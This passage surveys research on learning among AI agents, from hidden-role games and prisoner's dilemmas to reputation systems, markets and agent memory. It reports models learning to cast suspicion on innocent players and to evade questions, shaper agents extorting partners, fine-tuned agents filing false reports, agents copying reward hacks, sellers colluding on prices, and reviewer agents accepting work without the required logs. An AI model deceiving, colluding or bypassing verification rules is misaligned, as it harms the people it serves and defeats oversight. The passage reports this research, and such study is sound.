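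On the hidden side, the model learned a different way to deceive. It told fewer outright falsehoods (8% of speeches, down from 13%) but more often cast suspicion on players it knew to be innocent (34%, up from 22%). Vague accusations are harder for the other players to refute than false statements, which they can check against the record of the game. The hidden side's win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma-3-27B but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, so the model had apparently learned what deceives Gemma in particular.

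A similar shift appeared outside the games, in a test where an assistant had a reason to conceal bad news. Between the end of imitation and 240 updates, outright lies fell from 47% to 31% of dialogues, but evasions and partial lies rose from 27% to 45%. A developer who counted only outright lies would wrongly conclude that the model had become more honest.

Rewards for winning and losing alone also don't reliably teach models to work out hidden roles, according to other researchers' work cited in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (He and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds training objectives for reading other players and influencing them. Rewarding influence directly may make the problem of deception worse.

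Hidden-role games reward cooperation only between teammates, who win or lose together. Players never have to decide how far to trust someone whose interests only partly match their own, as buyers and sellers must.

### Why independent learners stop cooperating

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can be an equilibrium when agents remember earlier rounds, but agents that each train on their own reward seldom learn to cooperate.

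Suppose both agents currently cooperate half the time. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperating in one round instead of defecting costs an agent 1.5 points on average. It can recover the loss only if its partner responds by cooperating more in the next round. The partner's cooperation is then worth 3.5 points on average, or 3.15 with a discount factor of 0.9. Let r be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. The average gain from cooperating is:

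3.15r − 1.5

This is positive only if r is above 0.48. A randomly initialised network hardly responds to its partner's last move, so r starts near zero and both agents learn to defect. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 such pairs in a version where each agent gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and the average reward was −1.98.

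Language models are trained on a lot of text about fairness and reciprocity, so they might start with a higher r. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models from several families, after removing the game's name and calling the two actions A and B. The models started out more cooperative than pure defectors, but all of them learned to defect when trained on their own rewards.

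The same thing happened in a game with conversation. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. A hidden game of rock-paper-scissors decides which agent values each coin at 10 and which values each at 1. The agents exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If the agent that values the coins more always takes them all, each earns about 50 per round on average. The trained agents described their rock-paper-scissors hands honestly, but then both demanded all ten coins. This split the coins equally, so each agent earned an average of 27.5 per round.

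### Giving weight to the other agent's reward

A direct remedy is to train each agent with a weight w on the other's payoff, as in the earlier example of agents that represent different people. The thresholds there were 1/4 for cooperating with a defector and 2/3 for cooperating with a cooperator. Between these values, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner:

| Weight w | Better reply to a cooperator | Better reply to a defector | Equilibrium |
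|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defect (5 against 3) | Defect (1 against 0) | Both defect |
| 0.5 | Defect (5 against 4.5) | Cooperate (2.5 against 1.5) | One cooperates and the other defects |
| 0.8 | Cooperate (5.4 against 5) | Cooperate (4 against 1.8) | Both cooperate |

Moderate concern for others can therefore produce a stable arrangement in which one agent exploits the other.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and passes the rest to the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. With two agents, keeping s is equivalent to giving the other agent's reward a weight of w = (1 − s)/s, so at the threshold of 2/3 each can keep up to 60% of its reward. The level can't be lower than 1/n for n agents, because at that point everyone receives an equal share of the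 total, which is a team reward. The level also depends on how agents distribute what they give away. In one three-player game from *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), agents can keep 60% if they divide the rest equally, but 75% if they choose the recipients.

This assumes both sides use the weight. Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both rewards in the coin game, which corresponds to w = 1. When these agents played each other, they earned almost the maximum. Against an agent trained only on its own reward, they earned about a third as much as their opponent. A company that gave its agent such a weight would be relying on every other company to do the same.

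### Shaping how the other agent learns

An agent is safer if it makes its cooperation depend on the other's. Foerster and colleagues designed a learning rule called LOLA that can discover this by itself. An ordinary learner improves its policy against the other agent as it is now. A LOLA learner improves its policy against the other agent as it will be after its next training step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' weights and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards, the update is:

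change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each agent's weights, and δ and η are the step sizes. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ is how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's weights, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how agent 1's weights affect the direction agent 2 learns in.

In the earlier example, suppose agent 1 can adjust only its reciprocity, r, and agent 2 only its chance of cooperating. Agent 2's gradient towards cooperation is 3.15r − 1.5, so each unit of r raises it by 3.15. Agent 2's cooperation is worth 3.5 to agent 1, so the extra term is proportional to 3.15 × 3.5, or about 11, and pushes r upwards. The first term is zero if agent 1 still cooperates half the time overall, because reciprocating with a partner that isn't learning doesn't change agent 1's reward. Once r passes 0.48, agent 2's own reward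 favours cooperation.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06, close to full cooperation. Their behaviour matched tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other agent's last move) 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners.

LOLA needs the other agent's weights, or an estimate of them, and it assumes the other agent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes this assumption as inconsistent when both agents use LOLA, since each tries to shape the other's learning while assuming the other isn't doing the same. The computation also grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules LOLA out for language models.

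### Shaping with language models

Later methods need only repeated contact with the other learner, but shaping doesn't always lead to cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) paired two copies of a small Gemma model. One updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, called the shaper, updated only after every five episodes, so it could learn how its behaviour changed its partner over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner earned 0.10, less than the 1 that each would get from mutual defection. In a stag hunt, where the best outcome for each agent requires both to cooperate, the shaper raised both agents' rewards from 1.30 to 3.96.

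A shaper pursues its own reward, so it cooperates only when doing so increases that reward. Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes an earlier method in which the shaper learned extortion. It returned its partner's cooperation most of the time, which kept cooperation worthwhile for the partner, but defected often enough to take the larger share. When the researchers rewarded the shaper for the average payoff of both players, it led its partners to full cooperation.

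Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small networks. It changes only the advantage that training already uses:

adjusted A₁ = A₁ + βγ × A₂ × (discounted sum of A₁ over earlier rounds)

A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages in the current round, and β sets the strength of the effect. Agent 1 learns to help a partner that has been treating it well. Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +2 for agent 2, and that βγ is 1. If agent 1 has recently done well and the sum is +1, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 2 = +1, so training reinforces cooperation. If agent 1 has done badly and the sum is −1, the adjusted advantage is −1 − 2 = −3, so training discourages cooperation.

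The table gives average rewards per round in the coin game, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Agent trained on | Reward against itself | Reward against a selfish agent | The selfish agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward (selfish) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from cooperation in return for protection against exploitation. Piche and colleagues trained new agents, each to beat one fixed opponent. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the much larger model accepted this. The one trained against the Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

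The method isn't yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in selfish play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, failed. Training also uses the other agent's advantage estimates, which a competitor would be unlikely to share.

Training with a variety of partners may produce similar behaviour without a special learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to find out during the game and adapt. Adapting left them open to extortion, and the learners began to extort each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate, so both ended up cooperating. When Weis and colleagues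 removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents went back to defecting. Companies could vary training partners without access to one another's models, but nobody appears to have shown that this works for large language models.

In large populations, the effect of opponent shaping depends on the game. *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2026) simulated 200,000 learners. LOLA, an opponent-shaping method, made cooperation more common in a stag hunt. In a contest over food, where two aggressive agents injure each other, it delayed cooperation. In rock-paper-scissors, it reduced the variety of strategies. The agents met in random pairs for a single round at a time, so they could not use tit-for-tat.

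### Which outcome counts as fair

Agents that want to cooperate still have to choose among cooperative outcomes. They can do this with a welfare function, which gives each outcome a single score based on everyone's payoffs. Clifton and Riché describe two common ones in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*. The utilitarian function adds up the payoffs. The Nash function subtracts from each payoff what that agent would get if no agreement were reached, then multiplies the results.

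Suppose agents A and B can choose between two deals:

| Deal | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum | Nash product, if both get 0 without a deal | Nash product, if A gets 4 without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

X has the higher sum, while Y has the higher Nash product if neither agent has an alternative. If A could earn 4 elsewhere, X has the higher Nash product too. Maximising the sum gives the largest total, but only if a point is worth the same to both agents, which preference data cannot establish. The Nash product avoids that comparison, since doubling all of A's payoffs doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. However, under the Nash product an agent gains from having a good alternative, or from persuading others that it has one.

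Clifton and Riché propose agents that maximise an agreed welfare function and punish a partner that departs from it. Each agent keeps one policy for cooperating and another for punishing. It uses a statistical test to judge whether the partner's behaviour fits the agreement, and punishes only for a limited time. In their prisoner's dilemma, two of these agents cooperated with each other and defected against a selfish learner.

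The scheme depends on developers agreeing on a welfare function. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) points out that developers may reasonably choose different functions and train their agents separately. If A's agent maximises the sum and B's agent the Nash product, A's will insist on X and B's on Y. If each agent also punishes departures from its own function, it will treat the other as a defector, and both may end up with less than either deal offered. More training wouldn't help, because each agent is already pursuing what its developer considers fair. Before their agents meet, the developers would have to agree on a function and on what each side could get without a deal.

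## Sanctions, reputation and prices as feedback

Two developers can agree on a welfare function before their agents meet, but the developers of thousands of agents sharing a market or website rarely will. Feedback there has to come from the other participants, who may punish an agent, review it or refuse its price. This avoids having to appoint a judge, but the participants who give the feedback have their own interests.

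### Learning a norm from public disapproval

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Classifier Norm Model, in which agents learn what their group disapproves of from other agents' sanctions. Every agent can see all the sanctions, as if drivers kept a shared database of who had honked at whom. They can't see one another's rewards or weights, which competing companies would want to keep private.

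In one of the two test games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half get it from green ones, so they disagree about which colour to plant, and all would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, which makes free-riders easy to spot. Agents can also zap one another at short range. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and if a second follows soon afterwards, the target loses 10 points.

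The agents learn a norm as follows:

1. Whenever one agent has another in range, the system publishes what the first agent saw and whether it zapped. A zap counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier on these records to predict, from a single image, whether the group would disapprove.
3. An agent that zaps earns a bonus α if its classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 50% or more, and pays a penalty β if the chance is lower. In the main experiments β was twice α.
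4. Each agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize its berries plus these bonuses. Zaps hurt, so it also learns to avoid whatever the group zaps.

This can turn a small chance difference into a rule. Suppose that in early, random play, grey agents make up 60% of those zapped and 50% of those spared. Training gives the zapped and spared groups equal weight, so the classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 60 / (60 + 50), or 55%, for a grey agent and at 40 / (40 + 50), or 44%, for any other agent. Zapping a grey agent now earns a bonus, and zapping any other agent brings a penalty. The agents then punish free-riders more consistently, so the classifier becomes more confident after training on the next round of records.

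In both games, the groups earned more on average than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. They did not zap less often, and in the second game, which involved cleaning up pollution, they zapped more, so the improvement came from aiming punishment better.

The same process can settle on a norm that nobody likes. In some runs, agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who didn't, and the group ended up growing blue berries, which no agent prefers to red or green. A more accurate classifier would not help, because it predicts what the group punishes, which may differ from what is good for the group.

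The researchers also had to stop the classifier from learning after 50 million steps. Without this freeze, earnings rose early and then declined. This may be because once agents give up a behaviour, the records no longer contain examples of anyone punishing it, so the classifier stops classifying it as wrong. Agents in a real market could not freeze their norms for long, because the market would change.

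### Why a pointless rule helped

Agents have to learn how to enforce a norm, and they can practise only when another agent breaks one. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested whether adding a useless rule would give agents that practice.

Eight agents at a time gathered berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 types was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, the poison cut the value of that agent's later berries to 1 point each. The delay made it hard for an agent to tell which berry was responsible. Groups without any rule never learned to avoid the poisonous type.

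A second set of groups had a rule against eating the poisonous berry. Eating it marked the agent by changing its colour in the other agents' view. An agent gained a net 15 points for punishing a marked agent and lost 20 for punishing an unmarked one. The punished agent lost 35 points in either case. A third set of groups had this rule and another against eating a harmless berry, with the same mark and penalties.

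At first, the groups with two rules ate more forbidden berries and punished one another more than the groups with one rule did. Later they ate fewer, even though twice as many types were forbidden to them. They avoided the poison better throughout. Some groups with one rule went back to punishing agents at random, but none of the groups with two rules did.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) explains that the extra rule gives agents more opportunities to learn enforcement in general. If agents eat at random and all 24 berry types are equally common, one in every 24 berries eaten breaks a rule when there is one rule, and one in every 12 when there are two. Both offences look the same to other agents, so what they learn from punishing one applies to the other. Agents learn to comply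 once enforcement is reliable. A berry earns 4 points and being punished loses 35, so eating even a harmless forbidden berry loses points on average when the chance of punishment exceeds about 11%.

The extra rule had a drawback, since each correct punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points. Total earnings were clearly higher with two rules only in the third and fourth tenths of training. The rules, the marks and the reward for punishing were also built into the experiment, so it doesn't show that agents would invent any of them. A language model would probably need less practice than these networks, which began with no knowledge, because it can already read a rule and write a complaint.

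### False reports

Language models have a different weakness as enforcers, which is that some lie. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes simulations in which agents competed for attention on social media, for chatbot users or for fish in a shared lake. Each agent could report others for breaking the rules, and the platform removed every reported agent. Half the agents came from a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings.

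Those agents broke the rules more often, and in the first two settings they also filed many false reports against competitors. The platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same model's reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that self-interest also explains the accurate reports, because a rival that takes too many fish reduces everyone's catch.

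Their remedy gives each agent a reputation as a reporter:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

Here v is the number of its reports that a small checking model has confirmed. In the simple version, the penalty is the number of reports that failed the check. In the escalating version, the first failed report adds k to the penalty, the second adds 2k, the third 3k and so on. The table uses k = 3.

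| Reporter's record | Simple reputation | Escalating reputation |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 9 confirmed, 1 failed | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 5 confirmed, 5 failed | 0.54 | 0.13 |

The platform adds up the reputations of everyone who reports an agent and checks the agent's behaviour once the total reaches 0.67. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. Under the escalating version, it would take six reports from agents with the record in the last row. Mixing true reports with false ones therefore doesn't let an agent lie without losing influence.

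The next table shows how well each rule separated bad agents from good ones when the bad agents came from the fine-tuned model. Removing agents at random would score 1.

| What the platform does | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also removes the author of a failed report | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
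| Weights reports by simple reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Weights reports by escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing the author of a failed report did worse than chance among the chatbots, because good agents also make mistakes. But it was the best rule in all three settings when the researchers explicitly instructed the bad agents to abuse the system. Escalating reputation came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and opponent, so it is the safest choice for platform operators who don't know which opponents they will face. These simulations divided agents into good and bad, and nobody tried to fool the checking model.

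Public disapproval may also achieve little if it carries no penalty for the offender. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see how their teammates had cheated on a task. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". Disapproval came with a penalty in the berry games, whereas a "rejected" label by itself mainly shows other agents that the cheat exists.

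Too much punishment is also a danger. The 2026 position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists costly enforcement and cascades of punishment among the ways groups of agents can fail.

### Agents that pay one another

Agents can also influence one another with rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent scores 2 points more by defecting than by cooperating if the other agent cooperates, and 1 point more if the other defects. Suppose each agent promises to give the other 2.5 points for cooperating. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other does. When both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each agent keeps its 3 points.

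Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, had agents discover such payments for themselves. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate payment rule, which maps what it sees and what the others do to a reward for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase its own reward from the game plus the payments it received.
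3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payment rule to increase what it earned from the game in the second episode, minus a charge for the payments it made in the first.

The second episode is needed because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it. When the researchers instead made paying an ordinary action, agents rarely learned to use it well, because the benefit came in later episodes.

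In a game called Escape Room, one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that another can leave through a door and collect 10. Ordinary learners never managed this. Pairs with rules for rewarding each other came close to the maximum combined score of 9, with one agent rewarding the other for pulling the lever. In a larger game, one agent cleaned a river while the other rewarded it and picked the apples that clean water made possible. Late in training, the apple picker's rule became less accurate and also rewarded cleaning attempts that missed the waste, perhaps because the cleaner no longer made that mistake.

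An agent that pays another to cooperate can still defect itself. Suppose agent A defects and offers B 1.5 points for cooperating. B accepts because it would get only 1 point by defecting. A earns 5 points and keeps 3.5 after paying B, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, while B gets half of what mutual cooperation would bring. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the payer also defected and its partner learned to cooperate. Their total reward was lower than when both agents could pay.

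The recipients in these experiments could not refuse a reward from another agent, and the reward was used directly in their training. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent agents from misusing the ability to reward others. Khoriaty and Riché (2026), in *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, argue speculatively that agents able to help or hinder others during training could influence what those others learn. Paying a deployed agent money is less intrusive, because it changes which offers are worth accepting but does not change the agent's weights.

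### What reputation requires

Sanctions and payments work directly between agents that meet. Reputation extends the effect to strangers, because an agent that cheats one partner can lose business with the next. This requires lasting identities and an honest record that other agents can consult.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why identity matters. An agent gains 2 points by cheating a cooperative partner. If it gives up fewer than 2 points to get a new identity, and others trust newcomers, it does best by cheating every partner once and returning under another name. The others could protect themselves by defecting against each newcomer for its first two rounds. The newcomer would then earn 4 points less than under cooperation, so changing names would no longer be worthwhile, but honest newcomers and their partners would lose the same amount.

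Software makes a lasting identity even harder to establish. Anthropic notes that an agent "can be forked or repurposed at will", and that agents currently enter markets with no reputation to lose. If an owner copies an agent with a good record, both copies can claim the record, even if one of them then gets new instructions. An owner can also replace the model behind a trusted name. One advantage of copying is that the conduct of one copy is decent evidence about another with the same weights and instructions. But when many copies vouch for an agent, their endorsements are not independent.

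ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchains, is the most concrete attempt to build a reputation system for agents. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes its three registries, which hold agents' identities, feedback from clients, and proofs that an agent's work or software has passed some check. The paper distinguishes protocol identity from economic identity and finds that the standard provides only the first. A client can see that two reviews concern the same registered name, but not who is behind that name or whether that has changed.

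Early use has been discouraging. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined three blockchains and found that most registered identities were placeholders without a working agent. Fabricating a reputation took only one feedback record and cost $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The study also found widespread Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many different parties.

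The study recommends combining ratings with a median or a similar average, so that one extreme rating has little effect. That can't be enough by itself, because an attacker can submit several fake ratings. Four fake ratings of 100 would cost 22 cents in total on Ethereum, and they would raise the median of an agent with honest ratings of 60, 65 and 70 from 65 to 100. The study therefore also proposes grouping reviewers whose money comes from the same source and limiting each group's influence.

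Another approach limits the damage that a false reputation can do. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a high score does not limit how much a buyer might lose by trusting it. In its design, honest agents extend a limited amount of trust to their contacts, and fake identities have to share the trust their creator received. If honest agents have extended $100 of trust to a dishonest agent, they can lose no more than $100 to it and its fake identities, even if it creates a thousand of them.

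Both remedies leave the owner anonymous. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would give each person at most one root credential and tie every agent to a verified person, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, would require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a permanent cryptographic identity linked to a legal owner. Both proposals attach reputation to the owner instead of the agent. A person can't be copied, but an owner could also be a company, and companies can be set up fairly cheaply.

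The same paper proposes that agents put down a deposit for important tasks and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating gains $200 and the overseer catches half of all cheats, the deposit has to exceed $400 to make cheating unprofitable. An agent with no record could then be trustworthy from its first job, as long as its owner can afford the deposit and the overseer is reliable.

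### What a price measures

Unlike reputation, which describes an agent's past, a price can give the agent current feedback on how much others would lose if it got what it wants.

Suppose three agents want the same hour on a powerful computer, and the hour is worth $10 to agent A, $7 to B and $4 to C. In a second-price auction, each submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, A wins and pays $7. Without A, B would have won the hour and gained $7, so A's payment equals the loss it imposes on the others. A's profit of $3 is a difference reward because it equals the amount A's presence adds to the total value.

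No agent can gain by lying about its value, as long as each acts alone. A's bid determines whether A wins but not what A pays. If A bids $12, it still pays $7, and if it bids $6, it loses the hour and the $3 profit. If B bids $11, it wins but pays $10 for an hour worth $7 to it. The auctioneer therefore learns what the hour is worth to each agent without a judge or peer prediction.

The result fails if agents cooperate. If B agrees to stay out, A pays only $4, and the two can share the $3 that the seller loses. Two copies of one model with the same owner would have a strong incentive to do this.

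Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. An agent with a rich owner can outbid one whose owner needs the computer more, so the use that wins the auction is the most valuable only in terms of money.

### Equal budgets for unequal agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, build on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of a fair auction to propose removing differences in wealth from some of these markets. Every user's agent would receive the same amount of a special currency and bid with it for shared resources, such as computing power, access to data or priority in a queue. The outcome should pass an "envy test", meaning no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

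Such a market could show how much a choice matters to each person, which preference comparisons can't. Suppose the two colleagues who disagreed about a meeting time in the earlier example each have 100 credits for the month. The one who has to collect a child might bid 60 for the afternoon, while the other bids 20 for the morning. The higher bidder gets the afternoon but has fewer credits left for other things. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two assistants compete for the same holiday accommodation and the one that gives way receives a payment it can use for something its user cares about more.

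Payments could also divide credit within a team. If one agent relies on a second, which relies on a third, money can flow back along the chain according to how useful each contribution was. The paper doesn't say how to measure usefulness, so credit assignment remains a problem.

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which agents trade with one another. Its "permeability" is how much it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else. No company can choose the permeability alone, because it results from what everyone does.

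They raise several objections to their own proposal. Equal budgets don't produce equal bargaining power if one user's agent bids or negotiates better, and preliminary studies suggest that more capable agents get better deals. Agents may negotiate so often that small advantages add up. People without an agent would have no say. If users can buy the special currency with ordinary money, the differences in wealth would return.

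Agents' speed creates a risk to the whole system. Trading algorithms much simpler than today's agents contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010. If the agents' economy is connected to the human one, a similar collapse could spread to people's savings and jobs before anyone had time to intervene. A separate currency for agents would give people some protection, but not complete protection, because the agents' work is useful only if it affects the outside world.

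### Fees, contracts and circuit breakers

*Distributional AGI Safety* turns these ideas into rules for a market. One is to charge agents for the harm they cause others, as a pollution tax does. In the earlier example of a shared computing service, flooding the service gained an agent 2 points if the other agent kept to its fair share, and cost the other agent 3. With a fee of 2.5 for flooding, the payoffs become:

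| | B cooperates | B floods the service |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A floods the service** | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Cooperating is now better for each agent whatever the other does, and when both cooperate nobody pays the fee. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction to discourage spam. A tax of a tenth of a cent per request would have cost Anthropic's agents $2,400 when they sent 2.4 million requests to a job queue.

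Setting the right fee is the hard part. The paper's example is a shared database that becomes less useful as agents fill it with repetitive text. An agent would pay a high fee to add material that is 95% redundant and a low fee to add something new. But repetition is sometimes useful, such as when a second source confirms the first, and the researchers acknowledge that each kind of problem would need its own estimate of what information is worth.

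A contract written as software could withhold payment until the work meets its terms, including limits on computing power or access to data. A program can check those limits but not the quality of a report, so an AI judge would assess that. Payment would then be subject to all the weaknesses of AI judges. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly.

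Competition can also undermine safety. Suppose an agent that checks its work for safety costs $12 per task and one that doesn't costs $10. If buyers can't tell them apart, the safer agent loses its customers. The paper proposes certificates that let safer agents charge more. This works only if buyers think the added safety is worth at least the extra $2, or if a regulator makes the certificate compulsory.

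Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when transactions suddenly multiply or one group starts to monopolise resources. They might first raise fees or set a speed limit for particular agents, and pause all non-essential activity only as a last resort. Humans would still have to approve important actions, but the paper warns that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate them. Like *Virtual Agent Economies*, the paper offers designs rather than experiments. It recommends starting with narrow, controllable markets.

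### Sellers that match prices

Agents in a market can collude on prices, as they did in a pricing game that Anthropic ran. Three to eight agents sold goods that they bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on the public list.

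Collusion can make sense for each seller for the same reason that cooperation does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose four sellers pay $10 per item, charge $15 and share 100 customers equally. Each earns $125 per round. A seller that cuts its price by a cent takes all the customers and earns $499 that round, but if the others respond by dropping to $10, it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is better if the discount factor is at least 0.75. With eight sellers, the threshold rises to about 0.87. Collusion should therefore be harder to sustain in larger groups, but Anthropic observed it with up to eight sellers.

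The sellers in this game learned about one another from the price list, so banning private messages is not enough to prevent price-fixing. Hiding the list would also weaken competition, because buyers need it to compare offers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching market records for signs of price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. Matching prices are weak evidence, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely. Their price would be close to $10 instead of $15, so an investigator has to know what the goods cost.

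## Feedback that deployed agents give one another

Deployed agents can learn from one another through memory alone, as the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game did when they agreed on minimum prices. This makes them adaptable, but misleading results can undo what they learned in training.

### How one note can change behaviour

The simplest memory is the full history of an agent's work, which the agent rereads before each task. Because this history keeps growing, some systems store short lessons instead. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes altk-evolve, an open-source library that prompts a language model after each run to write one to three lessons about what to do differently next time. The library merges lessons that give the same advice, and the agent looks up the relevant ones for each new task. *Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each stored experience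 a score, which is closer to a reward. The score rises when the experience helps and falls when it misleads, so the agent gradually stops using bad advice.

A single remembered event can make an agent unsafe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that went through 100 simulated conversations. Its safety was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The agent concluded that refunds bring high ratings, and its safety fell sharply.

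They also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In one, a medical agent whose record favoured reassurance told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven leading models put past success ahead of the user's or company's interests in an average of 71.8% of cases when they had these records, and in none when they didn't. Telling the models to treat memories as references instead of rules reduced the average to 51.4%. Because the researchers designed the records to mislead, the test shows how strongly memory can affect an agent, but not how often this happens in practice.

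### A rule that the feedback contradicts

When agents check each other's work, as Avalon-M1's specialists did, each verdict is feedback for the agent that did the work. The reviewer may also get feedback later, when it becomes clear whether the verdict was right. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang (2026) studied what reviewers learn from this in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*. Two agents play ten episodes, each with the same steps:

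1. Each agent uses tools to complete its own task, such as deciding whether a program has a bug. The system logs every tool call.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete log.
4. The game reveals whether each verdict was right. Every right verdict earns both agents 10 points.
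5. Each agent writes a private note and keeps it, along with the rest of the history, for later episodes.

A log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but an agent's messages can carry only about 1,000 in total, so the rule always requires rejection. Yet in 93.6% of runs across ten models, the agents came to accept each other's work without the log.

In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the feedback, which is accurate. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it without the log earns 10p points on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The model they studied, Qwen3.6-27B, completes about 87% of its tasks correctly, so accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule by rejecting therefore learns after most episodes that its verdict was wrong. One such agent eventually wrote, "I shouldn't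 automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and accepted in the next episode.

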